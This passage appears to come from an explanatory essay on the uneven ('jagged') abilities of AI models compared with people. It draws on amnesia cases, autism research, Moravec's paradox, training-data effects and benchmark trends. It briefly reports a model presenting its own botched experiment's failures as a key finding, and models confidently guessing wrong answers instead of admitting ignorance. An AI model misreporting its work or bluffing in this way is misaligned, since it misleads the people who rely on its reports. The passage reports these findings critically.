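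The separation is useful because these two agents would look equal on a single score. But it requires a way to rate difficulty, and the result can depend on whose failures define difficulty. If a task is difficult when most people fail at it, a typical person will succeed at most easy tasks and fail at most hard ones, so people will look general almost by definition. An AI system that solves research problems but misreads everyday scenes will look much less general. Rating difficulty by how often AI models fail would instead make the models look general and people look uneven.

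#### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues summarize unevenness with a jaggedness index, J, which is the standard deviation of a system's standard scores:

J = √(((z₁ − z̄)² + (z₂ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N)

Each z is the system's standard score on a task, limited to 3 in either direction as before. N is the number of tasks, and z̄ is the system's average score. With only two tasks, J is simply half the difference between the two scores. Morris and colleagues compare two Google models in this way:

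| | Mathematics exam | Visual puzzles | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro dominated its predecessor because it scored higher on both tasks. It was also less jagged, because its puzzle score rose from 41% to 75% while its mathematics score had less room to improve. Two tasks can illustrate the method, but they cannot show that Google's models were becoming less jagged in general.

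The index depends on the choice of human baseline. If the mathematics scores compared the models with ordinary adults instead of strong students, both models would probably reach the limit of 3. Their jaggedness would then be 2.01 and 1.26, much higher than in the table, even though the models' answers had not changed.

Because of the limit, a system that is far enough above people at everything, or far enough below them at everything, counts as perfectly smooth, however uneven its abilities are. For example, suppose a system is 4 standard deviations above the human average on one task and 40 above it on another. Without the limit, its index would be 18. With the limit, both scores become 3 and the index is 0.

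Whether this is a defect depends on what the index is for. If a user wants to know where a system might unexpectedly do worse than a person, it does not matter that the index ignores differences among superhuman abilities. But a falling index would not show that AI was developing a more human pattern of abilities, because it could fall to zero just from every score passing the limit. Morris and colleagues accept that the limit is somewhat arbitrary, and they suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance, or using a statistic based on medians. A percentile would make the limit easier to interpret, but the index would still ignore differences above it.

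### Whether crossings matter if they are brief

Many people who use a single scale for AI and people know that it is a simplification. They think it is good enough because AI will not remain better than people at some tasks and worse at others for long.

*Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, a 2025 post, argues that no one-dimensional scale can hold both people and AI. Its example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write computer code and dozens of languages but produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. One reader replied that AI would probably go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, so the simple graph would still show the main trend. Another reader tried the same request on OpenAI's o3, which succeeded.

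*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a newsletter article, supports the reply with a parody called "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines". The parody claims that no machine could be larger than a person, because size can mean height, weight or volume and people differ on all of them. The claim is absurd because a truck is larger than a person by all three measures.

The parody is less helpful when one thing exceeds another on some measures but not others. A long ladder is taller than a person but lighter, and it is unclear which is larger. Compared with experts, leading AI models are still more like the ladder than the truck, since they are better at some tasks and worse at others.

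At a given rate of improvement, the more the strengths of models and people differ, the longer the period in which each is better at some tasks. In the earlier example, where their patterns were opposite, a model starts to outperform a person on some tasks when its level is 20 points below the person's, and it does not outperform the person on all of them until it is 20 points above. That period would last four years if the model improved by 10 points a year, and one year if it improved by 40.

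The four-axis model gives a rough estimate of about five years for the real period. Leading models have been above every human group in science since 2023, and the lab's main forecast, made before Astra, had them passing top performers in fluid intelligence by mid-2028. However, the 95% intervals on the forecasts are wide and reach as far as 2035. The estimate also covers only abilities that have been tested in both people and machines.

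Some weaknesses might last much longer. A commenter on the newsletter article expected AI systems to remain very bad at certain things however skilled they became, just as brilliant people have blind spots. A few such weaknesses would rule out strict dominance, but the overall ranking could still be clear. If a system were 20 points ahead of people on nine abilities and 40 points behind on a tenth, people would rank higher only if the tenth ability counted for more than a third of the total.

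The reply therefore works better for a graph covering several decades than for decisions about current systems. A company deciding what to delegate this year needs to know about the crossings, even if they will be gone by 2030.

### What would settle the question

A fuller set of human scores would be the most useful new evidence. In the lab's first study, most groups of people had results on only two to four benchmarks. Experts rarely take easy tests, and crowd workers rarely take hard ones. Filling these gaps would show whether the human groups can be ranked in a single order on each kind of task, which had to be assumed in the four-axis model. Running the older tests on current AI models would replace the guesswork about the fourth axis.

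Researchers would also learn more from answers to individual questions than from total scores, which can hide crossings within a single benchmark. Prunty and colleagues suggest giving people selected parts of their question set, since nobody could complete all of it. Researchers could then compare human and AI profiles on the same dimensions and test whether their shapes differ.

With such data, researchers could fit a one-axis and a multi-axis model to people and AI systems, then use each model to predict which of them would do better on tests not used in the fitting. A single scale would be justified if the one-axis model correctly predicted nearly as many of these outcomes as the multi-axis model. The tests would have to include both tasks that are easy for people and tasks that are easy for machines, because researchers can always make a single scale fit by omitting one kind.

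## Whether uneven human minds are a fair comparison

People's abilities are uneven too. Under the assumptions used earlier for ten abilities, in nine of every eleven pairs of people, each person is better than the other at something. Yet nobody concludes that most people lack general intelligence. Some supporters of the view that AI is already general therefore argue that unevenness alone cannot show that a machine lacks general intelligence. Chen and colleagues made similar comparisons in *Nature*.

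The argument is only meant to refute the rule that a mind must be even to be general, and one clear exception is enough to do that. It doesn't show that any particular machine is intelligent, or settle whether human unevenness resembles that of AI systems in size and kind.

### A normal IQ without new memories

The best-known exception is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. In 1953, when he was in his twenties and unable to work because of epilepsy, a surgeon removed part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. This included much of the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories of facts and events. His seizures became less disabling, but he could no longer remember what had just happened to him. At an examination in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953. He also denied having spoken to anyone beforehand, although he had just been talking to a doctor.

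Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, described H.M. and nine other patients. They measured IQ with the Wechsler-Bellevue Intelligence Scale and memory with the Wechsler Memory Scale, which gives a "memory quotient". The average on both is about 100. They reported both scores for five patients:

| Patient | Part of the temporal lobes removed | IQ | Memory quotient |
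|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | Both sides, 8 cm back from the tips | 112 | 67 |
| D.C. | Both sides, 5.5 cm | 122 | 70 |
| M.R. | Both sides, 5 cm | 123 | 81 |
| E.G. | One side only, 9 cm | 93 | 90 |
| I.S. | Both sides, 4 cm, sparing the hippocampus | 122 | 125 |

H.M.'s IQ had been 104 before the operation, and further tests found no deficits in his perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. But he scored zero at learning difficult word pairs, and he could not recall a task once he had turned to a new one. I.S. had a severe mental illness and suffered brain damage during surgery, yet her two scores nearly matched. So illness and surgery in general do not explain the gap between the two scores in the first three patients.

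H.M.'s IQ also remained fairly stable. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives it as 116 at age 44 and 112 at age 71–72.

The case of a patient known as KA weakens the objection that H.M. was relying on vocabulary and arithmetic he had learned while his memory still worked. According to *Refining understanding of working memory buffers through the construct of binding*, KA suffered a severe lack of oxygen around birth and had had memory problems since childhood. At 36 he had an IQ of 97 and a memory quotient of 53. He must have kept some ability to store information, since he learned words and facts, but he reached an average IQ with a very poor memory for events.

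A better objection is that no task on the IQ test required remembering something new the next day, which H.M. could not do. His normal score therefore partly reflects what psychologists chose to include, and he would have scored lower on a test with a section on lasting memory. Still, few people would conclude from his reasoning tests that he had no general intelligence.

People often compare AI models that store nothing between sessions, such as GPT-5, to the amnesia patient H.M. His memory was in some ways worse than theirs, because he lost track of a task as soon as another began, while a model can keep a whole conversation available until the session ends.

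In other ways he could learn more than such a model. Over three days, he got steadily better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember practicing. He could also draw an accurate floor plan of a house he had moved into five years after the operation. Without saved notes, GPT-5 would have started from the same point every day.

H.M.'s case shows that general intelligence does not require a normal memory for new events, but not that such a memory is unimportant. His family looked after him for years, and few employers could have used a worker who forgot each task when he started the next. His case therefore supports the claim that AI has general intelligence in the everyday sense, but not the claim that it can take over most human work.

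### What opposite deficits show

H.M.'s scores alone do not prove that memory and reasoning are separate abilities. Both might depend on a single resource, with memory tests needing more of it. Moderate brain damage would then lower memory scores and leave reasoning scores almost unchanged.

Neuropsychologists test whether two abilities are separate by looking for a double dissociation, meaning two patients with opposite deficits. The patient H.M. could briefly hold a few digits in mind but could not form lasting memories. Other patients, with damage elsewhere in the brain, can repeat back only two or three digits but learn new material normally. If both tasks used the same resource and one simply needed more of it, nobody could lose the easier ability and keep the harder one. *Dynamic Hippocampal and Prefrontal Contributions to Memory Processes and Representations* describes double dissociations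 as the strongest evidence that studies of brain damage provide.

Abilities can rise and fall together across a healthy population, producing a general factor, even though an injury can remove one ability and spare the rest. Karpathy contrasts AI with the human brain, where he says abilities are correlated and improve together. This describes normal development and doesn't show that human abilities are inseparable.

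These inferences have limits. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* cautions that researchers cannot rule out problems that existed before the damage. The abilities may also be less separate than they first appeared. Early studies found H.M.'s language intact, for example, but some later researchers reported subtle language deficits that his IQ scores did not show.

### Savant syndrome and uneven profiles in autism

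People with savant syndrome have a developmental condition, often autism, and a talent far above their general level of ability. In rare cases the talent would be exceptional in anyone. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* gives the example of the artist Stephen Wiltshire, who draws highly detailed cityscapes from memory.

In the argument about AI, a supporter can cite these talents as further evidence that intelligent people have uneven abilities, and a skeptic can reply that the same talents show how little one brilliant ability reveals about a person's other abilities.

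Estimates of how common such talents are depend heavily on the definition. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant* reports that about half of people with savant syndrome are autistic and that 10–30% of autistic people have exceptional abilities. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* (Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron, 2014) found a talent in 62.6% of 254 autistic people. It counted any skill that parents said was above both the person's general level and the level expected for their age, even if the person had since lost it. Studies that counted only current talents found lower rates.

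People with savant talents usually have much more general ability than the popular picture suggests. Among the 171 people in the same study who had taken a full Wechsler test, those with a talent had an average IQ of about 90, compared with about 80 for those without one. Meilleur and colleagues also cite earlier research in which nobody with a talent had a nonverbal IQ below 50. In this respect, people with savant talents differ from a chess program, which can only play chess.

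Uneven test profiles are common in autism even without a special talent. Ferreira, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Profile of Autism and Intellectual Disorder in Wechsler’s Scales*, combined 31 studies. Autistic people without an intellectual disability had these average scores, on a scale where the general population averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15:

| Part of the test | Average score |
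|---|---|
| Perceptual reasoning | 100.2 |
| Verbal comprehension | 98.7 |
| Working memory | 92.3 |
| Processing speed | 88.1 |
| Full-scale IQ | 95.0 |

The 12-point difference between reasoning and speed probably understates how uneven individuals are, because opposite strengths and weaknesses cancel out in an average. If one person is strong in verbal tasks and weak in visual ones, and another is the reverse, their average scores on the two kinds of task may be similar.

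The choice of test can also change how intelligent an autistic person appears. Soulières, Dawson and colleagues (2011), in *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence II*, studied 32 adults with Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis for autistic people whose early speech was not delayed. On average they scored at the 47th percentile on the Wechsler test but at the 74th on Raven's Progressive Matrices, the pattern-completion test. A comparison group also scored higher on Raven's (81st percentile) than on the Wechsler (69th), so part of the gap comes from the tests themselves. In children with Asperger syndrome, the gap was only seven percentile points and not significantly larger than in other children.

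This research also shows that some psychologists did deny general intelligence to people with uneven abilities, which complicates the premise that we do not. Soulières and colleagues quote one who concluded that autistic people lack "both the grounding and the mental flexibility for intelligent thought", whatever their strengths on particular tests. They argue instead that autistic intelligence is unusual but real and general, and that standard tests underestimate it. The premise is therefore better stated as the claim that it is a mistake to dismiss a person's strengths because they come with unusual weaknesses. Someone who dismisses a machine's strengths on the same grounds needs a further reason.

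### How uneven ordinary people are

A large gap between a person's best and worst scores is normal, even among people without a rare condition. Suppose a test has ten parts, scores are normally distributed and any two parts have a correlation of 0.5. The average gap between a person's best and worst scores would be about 2.2 standard deviations, or 33 points on the IQ scale. About 60% of people would have a gap of at least 30 points, and only about 1% would have a gap of less than 15.

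Meilleur and colleagues' control group seems to contradict this, because only five of 38 people without autism (13.2%) had what they called a perceptual peak. However, they looked for peaks on just two tasks, involving colored blocks and musical pitch, and a peak had to be at least one standard deviation above the person's own IQ. The method also made peaks rarer among the controls, because task scores were relative to the control group, whose IQs were above the national average. A control with the group's average IQ had to score about 1.5 standard deviations above the control average to qualify, while a typical autistic participant needed only about 0.6. This probably accounts for part of the difference between 13.2% and the 57.5% they found in autistic people.

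The same assumptions let us compare ordinary people with the two Google models that Morris and colleagues scored on a mathematics exam and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two standard scores were 3.0 apart. Only about three people in 1,000 would have a gap that large between two tests chosen in advance. Gemini 3 Pro's scores were 1.8 apart, and about seven people in 100 would have a gap at least that large. On these two tests, Gemini 3 Pro's unevenness was within the normal human range, though it might not have been if ordinary adults had been the baseline for the exam.

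### Why people come out smooth

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric". Their jaggedness index measures every score relative to the human average, so the average human profile has a jaggedness of zero, whatever people are good or bad at. If researchers used the average score of AI models as the baseline instead, the average model would score zero and people would look jagged.

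This convention applies only to the average. Under the assumptions above, an individual would typically have an index of about 0.65 on ten tests and 0.40 on two. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1.50 on its two tests, and Gemini 3 Pro had 0.91. The claim that AI is more jagged than a typical person could therefore turn out to be false. It is true by definition that AI is jagged and humanity is not, so that comparison cannot count as evidence against machine intelligence.

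Measuring machines against people is still useful because people designed most jobs, exams and software around human strengths and weaknesses, and expect others to share them. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see a model do one thing brilliantly may overestimate how well it does everything else. This mistake comes from the habit of judging general ability by one strong performance, which usually works with people.

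### Differences in how people and models fail

Most people share a base of everyday competence, even though their other abilities vary. Someone who is hopeless at mathematics can usually recognize a friend, follow a story and tell whether a box will fit through a door. GPT-6 Astra is skilled at mathematics but did far worse than people on Guo and colleagues' questions about everyday scenes.

Results from Raven's test also suggest that people with unusual profiles find mostly the same puzzles difficult as other people do. Soulières and colleagues compared how hard each of the 60 puzzles was for adults with Asperger syndrome and for other adults, and found a correlation of 0.90. In children it was 0.94. However, a high correlation is fairly easy to get on a test that runs from trivial to very hard puzzles, and this one covers only a single kind of reasoning.

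Some people lack part of this shared base. D.C., the patient with an IQ of 122, could not find his way to his own bed in the hospital. Everyday competence is therefore not a strict requirement for human intelligence. It matters mainly because it lets us predict what someone can do. If a woman has passed her law exams, we can safely assume that she can read a bus timetable. A model's exam result is much weaker evidence about its other abilities, because the model may not share the base that supports this inference in people.

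People can also notice a weakness and work around it. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that AI models often lack this ability, which is part of metacognition. They asked three leading models from late 2025 to build a web page for practicing three chess endgames with checkmate in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces, but none could reliably complete the task in one attempt, usually because they made up impossible positions. One page already included chess software that could have checked the positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the movable pieces but would have made sure the endgames worked.

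Mineault and colleagues expected newer models to handle this example correctly, but the weakness has persisted in a subtler form. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, did not detect that Mollick's projects had become too long or too dull.

Mineault and colleagues also present statistical evidence based on how success declines as tasks get longer. If every step carries the same risk of a fatal error, the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time is about 0.32 of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. This ratio was about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, and 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that the risk of failure falls more during a task, as one would expect of someone who catches and repairs mistakes.

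The ratios imply different chances of success on a task ten times as long as one that the person or system completes half the time. With Weibull curves, a standard choice for this kind of data, the chance would be about 21% for people and 3% for the models, compared with 0.1% if the risk of failure were constant. The ratio for models hardly changed while the length of task they could complete half the time grew from four minutes to 16 hours.

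Better error correction could explain the human figure, but so could differences in skill. If the figure combines people of different skill, the weaker ones will tend to fail early and leave the stronger ones to attempt the rest, so the risk of failure would appear to drop even if nobody corrected a mistake.

Not all people notice their weaknesses, either. M.R. was embarrassed by her forgetfulness, but D.C. denied having heard a name that the examiner had just told him, and KA repeats himself without realizing it. A lack of self-monitoring makes a person or machine less reliable, but it doesn't rule out general intelligence.

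AI systems can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks almost identical. For example, the leading models of 2025 did much better on Raven's puzzles when they were described in words than when they were shown as pictures.

Brain damage can produce similar results in people. After reading a list of words aloud, most people tend to complete the letters "fra" with a word from the list. H.M. did this with words he had known before his operation, but not with words that had entered the dictionary after 1965, such as "fractal". He could hardly learn new words, which explains the difference. Likewise, poor vision explains the models' trouble with images of Raven's puzzles. Often, though, nobody knows in advance which small change will make a model fail.

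Mineault and colleagues argue that the type of failure matters as well as the number. Suppose two assistants each get 5% of their work wrong. One makes mistakes mainly on difficult cases and says when it is unsure, so a manager can check those cases. The other makes mistakes anywhere, including on easy cases, and always sounds equally confident, so the manager has to check everything, which makes it less useful despite the same error rate.

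### What the comparison can support

Human unevenness is a good reply to the claim that a machine cannot be general if it is bad at some things. H.M. alone is enough to refute that claim, and ordinary people's test scores show that large gaps are common. The reply works even if AI's gaps are larger or stranger than most people's, because under the claim any gap, however small or familiar, would rule out generality.

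The unevenness of human minds does not show that a particular model is general. Chen and colleagues argue that we should not demand more evidence from machines than from people. But we need only a little evidence about a person because we already know a great deal about what people have in common. It is therefore not a double standard to test machines more broadly, at least until researchers know which abilities reliably go together in machines, as they already know for people.

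## Why AI abilities are uneven, and whether the gaps are closing

People's abilities develop together closely enough that one predicts the others fairly well. Whether the same will become true of AI systems depends partly on why their abilities are uneven now. If the cause is something developers can change, such as the training data, changing it may close the gaps. If the cause is how the systems learn, further training could improve every ability and still leave the weak ones far behind.

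### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He gave much the same evolutionary explanation as Goldfeder and colleagues. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec suspected that it seems hard only because people are not yet good at it.

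If tasks that are harder for people were reliably easier for AI, one could list tasks from hardest to easiest for people and expect AI to master them in that order. AI development would then have the fixed sequence that a single path requires.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the rule, and that it seems true because of which tasks AI researchers discuss. Thousands of tasks, such as judging how bright an image is, are easy for both people and computers, and programmers solve them without comment. Others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both, and researchers make too little progress on them to say much. Researchers focus on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, such as playing soccer and searching the web.

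Suppose there are 1,000 tasks of each of these four kinds. Then half of the tasks that people find easy are hard for AI, and so are half of the tasks that people find hard, so a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for AI. But if we ignore the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for AI.

Nobody has counted the tasks of each kind, so this argument shows that the paradox lacks evidence, not that it is false. Recent results are mixed. GPT-6 Astra's success at research mathematics and its failures on everyday scenes are what Moravec would have expected. However, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had models score philosophical arguments in 2026, the models did worse than people at this highly abstract task, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue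 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The paradox also doesn't predict how long a task will stay hard. Researchers cited computer vision as an example until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. The improvement came from running neural networks on graphics chips, and most of the scientific ideas behind it were older than Moravec's book.

### What the training data contains

A language model learns to predict what comes next in the sequences it trains on, so its abilities depend on what those sequences contain. An experiment Bhatia published in September 2026 shows how this can make a model fail at the easiest version of a task it otherwise does almost perfectly.

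The task was the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until they are in order. Bhatia took a small model of the same type as those behind ChatGPT and trained it on nothing but solutions to this puzzle:

1. Each solution was a string of symbols. The first 16 recorded the starting board, square by square. Each later symbol named the tile that moved next, and a period marked the end.
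2. A conventional program, the "teacher", solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and the model trained on the resulting strings.
3. To play, the model received the 16 symbols for a new board and continued the string, always with the symbol it gave the highest probability.

The trained model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards, and on 2,996 of them it made exactly the moves the teacher would have made. It could not have memorized the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and the training set covered about one in ten million.

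Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from solved. It made a few moves, then lost by trying to move a tile that could not move. It also lost when the board was already in order and it only had to write the period. The model had given its wrong opening moves a probability of more than 97%.

The random scrambling explains these failures. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million starting boards probably included none. Solved boards and those one move away are far rarer, at three in more than ten trillion. The model played almost perfectly on boards like those in its training data, but its accuracy fell sharply on easier ones.

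In another sense, the model had trained on plenty of nearly finished boards. Every one of the million solutions passed through a board one move from the end, and the model completed nearly all of its own games from there. But none of its training strings began with such a board. It had learned something narrower than the rule a person would apply to any board, which is to slide the tiles until they are in order and then stop.

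Large models learn from far more varied material, which includes plenty of easy cases in most subjects. Bhatia's experiment therefore shows that training data can make a model's abilities uneven, but not how much of the unevenness in a model like Astra comes from its training data. The closest equivalent of the missing boards may be facts that people rarely write down because everyone knows them, such as whether a sofa will go around a corner.

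The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes evidence from larger models. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the older problems or close copies of them. In another study, several models did much worse when researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, the task was to work out how many kiwis Oliver had picked over three days, and the added detail was that five of them were smaller than average, which doesn't change the answer of 190.

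The Yale Review article also suggests a deeper cause: people learn by acting on the world out of curiosity, while a model in training passively receives text. This explanation is harder to test, and it fits poorly with the results of ARC-AGI-3, where models learned unfamiliar games by experimenting.

Sometimes a weakness mainly reflects what developers have chosen to work on. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott pointed out that the startup Sesame AI had much better voice models than the largest AI companies. They inferred that hearing lagged behind other abilities because the large companies gave it a low priority, not because it was difficult.

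### Answers that a computer can check

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This is easy when a computer can do the scoring, for instance by running the model's code or checking its answer to a math problem. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* contrasts chess with law. A program can play millions of games of chess and get the result of each one immediately, but there is no quick and accurate way to determine which of a million legal arguments are good.

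If this is a major cause, models should be strongest where computers can check the answers, and they mostly are. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) attributes a growing share of progress to methods developers apply after initial training, and lists mathematics and coding among the areas of greatest improvement.

Work that requires judgment has lagged. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of abilities that matter for AI research. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

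*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found a similar difference in October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee's work. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgment. Fable was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. Astra ran an experiment on other models with a length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

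These results do not prove that reinforcement learning is the cause. Programmers and mathematicians also publish a great deal of text, so the training data could explain some of the same strengths. Some persistent weaknesses are also on tasks whose answers are easy to check. For example, a computer can score a count of the objects in a labeled image, but Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems still struggled to count objects in images in early 2026. Automatic checking helps only if developers also build suitable tasks and train models on them.

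### How the input reaches the model

Some failures may come from how a model receives its input. Software first splits text into tokens, which are often whole words or groups of letters, and replaces each with a number. A model might receive "strawberry" as two or three numbers, none of which shows how many r's the word contains. A person can count the r's by looking at the word, but the model must have learned the spelling of each piece from other text.

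Token splitting could also explain Karpathy's example of a model that failed to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. If the digits after the point are split into the tokens "11" and "9", the model may treat 9.11 as larger because 11 is larger than 9. But 9.11 also comes after 9.9 when numbering software versions and book sections, so the training data is an equally plausible explanation.

A similar problem affects visual puzzles. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic and found that models did much worse. Doubling the width and height of a 10-by-10 grid turns 100 squares into 400. A person would hardly notice, but the model has about four times as much input to process.

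Token splitting cannot be the whole explanation. In Bhatia's experiment every tile had its own symbol, so splitting did not obscure any tile, but the model still failed on the easiest boards. Token splitting also has little to do with Fable's cluttered chart.

### Three ways a profile could change

All of these causes leave room for improvement, because developers can add data, build new tasks for reinforcement learning and change how models receive images and text. As they do so, an uneven profile could develop in three ways:

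- Filling: weak abilities catch up while strong ones stand still.
- Parallel rise: all abilities improve, and the differences between them persist.
- Moving gaps: old weaknesses disappear, and new ones show up on harder tasks.

On a test with a maximum score, gaps between abilities can seem to be closing when all the abilities are in fact improving together. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, so a newer model with higher scores in other areas would look more even whether or not its mathematics had improved. The limit in the jaggedness index has the same effect.

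Outside such tests, strong abilities have clearly kept improving, which rules out pure filling in, where only the weak abilities improve. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check, and that it solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

### What the dated results show

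#### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, from architecture to video animation. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

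AI improved very quickly in an area where it had been weak, though not all of the improvement came from the models. For the Fable 5 result, the testers gave agents better tools for operating a computer, a larger budget, and a second agent to criticize their work.

The rise in the total also does not mean that performance became more even across the projects in the index. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional and found that the models, including Fable 5, did no worse on the longer ones. The models could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

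#### Task length by field

METR's time horizons allow a more direct comparison of progress across fields. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that models could complete tasks of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, science questions and contest mathematics, with these horizons doubling every two to six months. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says that trends in other fields are similarly exponential but start from different levels. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

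This is close to a parallel rise. If the horizons in two fields double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. Suppose one field's horizon is 100 times shorter than the other's, and both double every four months. Multiplying a horizon by 100 takes about 6.6 doublings, so the weaker field is a little over two years behind. When it reaches the stronger field's current level, the stronger field's horizon will still be about 100 times longer.

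In software, growth has been rapid:

| Model | Length of software task completed about half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week |

The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the figure for GPT-5, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives those for the two Claude models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest figure, which METR measured with a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about 17-fold in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra. The recent estimates are much less precise than the early ones. For example, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the original tasks were still hard enough for it.

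AI systems used to be far behind people at operating a computer with a mouse and keyboard. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives an early result from OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, in which people got about 73% right, with a median time of 112 seconds, and the best systems got a little over 40%. As scores rose, testers moved to a newer version, OSWorld 2.0. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on it, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, so these figures do not show that AI has caught up with people.

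Gaps also persist from one model to the next within a single company. In September, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was weaker in software engineering than in mathematics. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on a test covering 11 fields, from chip design to law, but still called it bad at software engineering.

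#### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have said that it did not know. The firm calls this the hallucination rate. It is a percentage of only the questions that the model fails to answer correctly, so a model with a high rate can still know a great deal. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The last column shows what each rate would mean for a model that could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly:

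| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 |

GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the top two models on Epoch's index in November, but it has the highest rate here, so a model's general capability evidently does not determine how often it guesses. Gemini 4 Argon's low rate shows that developers can largely solve the problem, though a model could also get a low rate by being too reluctant to answer.

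Khoja and Hiscott had expected ordinary engineering to solve hallucination. They reported that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test similar to AA-Omniscience, while Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often. A year later, Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on half of the AA-Omniscience questions it could not answer. The tests differ, and the SimpleQA figure is a percentage of all questions, so these results don't show that Claude got worse. But they give no sign that the gap is closing steadily in every company's models.

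#### Visual tests that are easy for people

Models have gained quickly on people in some tests of vision. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8% on part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning test, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8%. The human average was 88.9%, so the gap shrank from 45 points to 18 in 15 months. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%, still below the average person. The best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible.

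Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering would be enough for vision too. A year later, Guo and colleagues found a gap of almost 40 points between people and GPT-6 Astra on everyday scenes. Their questions differ from those in SPACE, and many require understanding people or causes as well as seeing well. Astra may have overcome most of GPT-5's difficulties with SPACE and still have trouble with these scenes.

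### How the choice of tests distorts the picture

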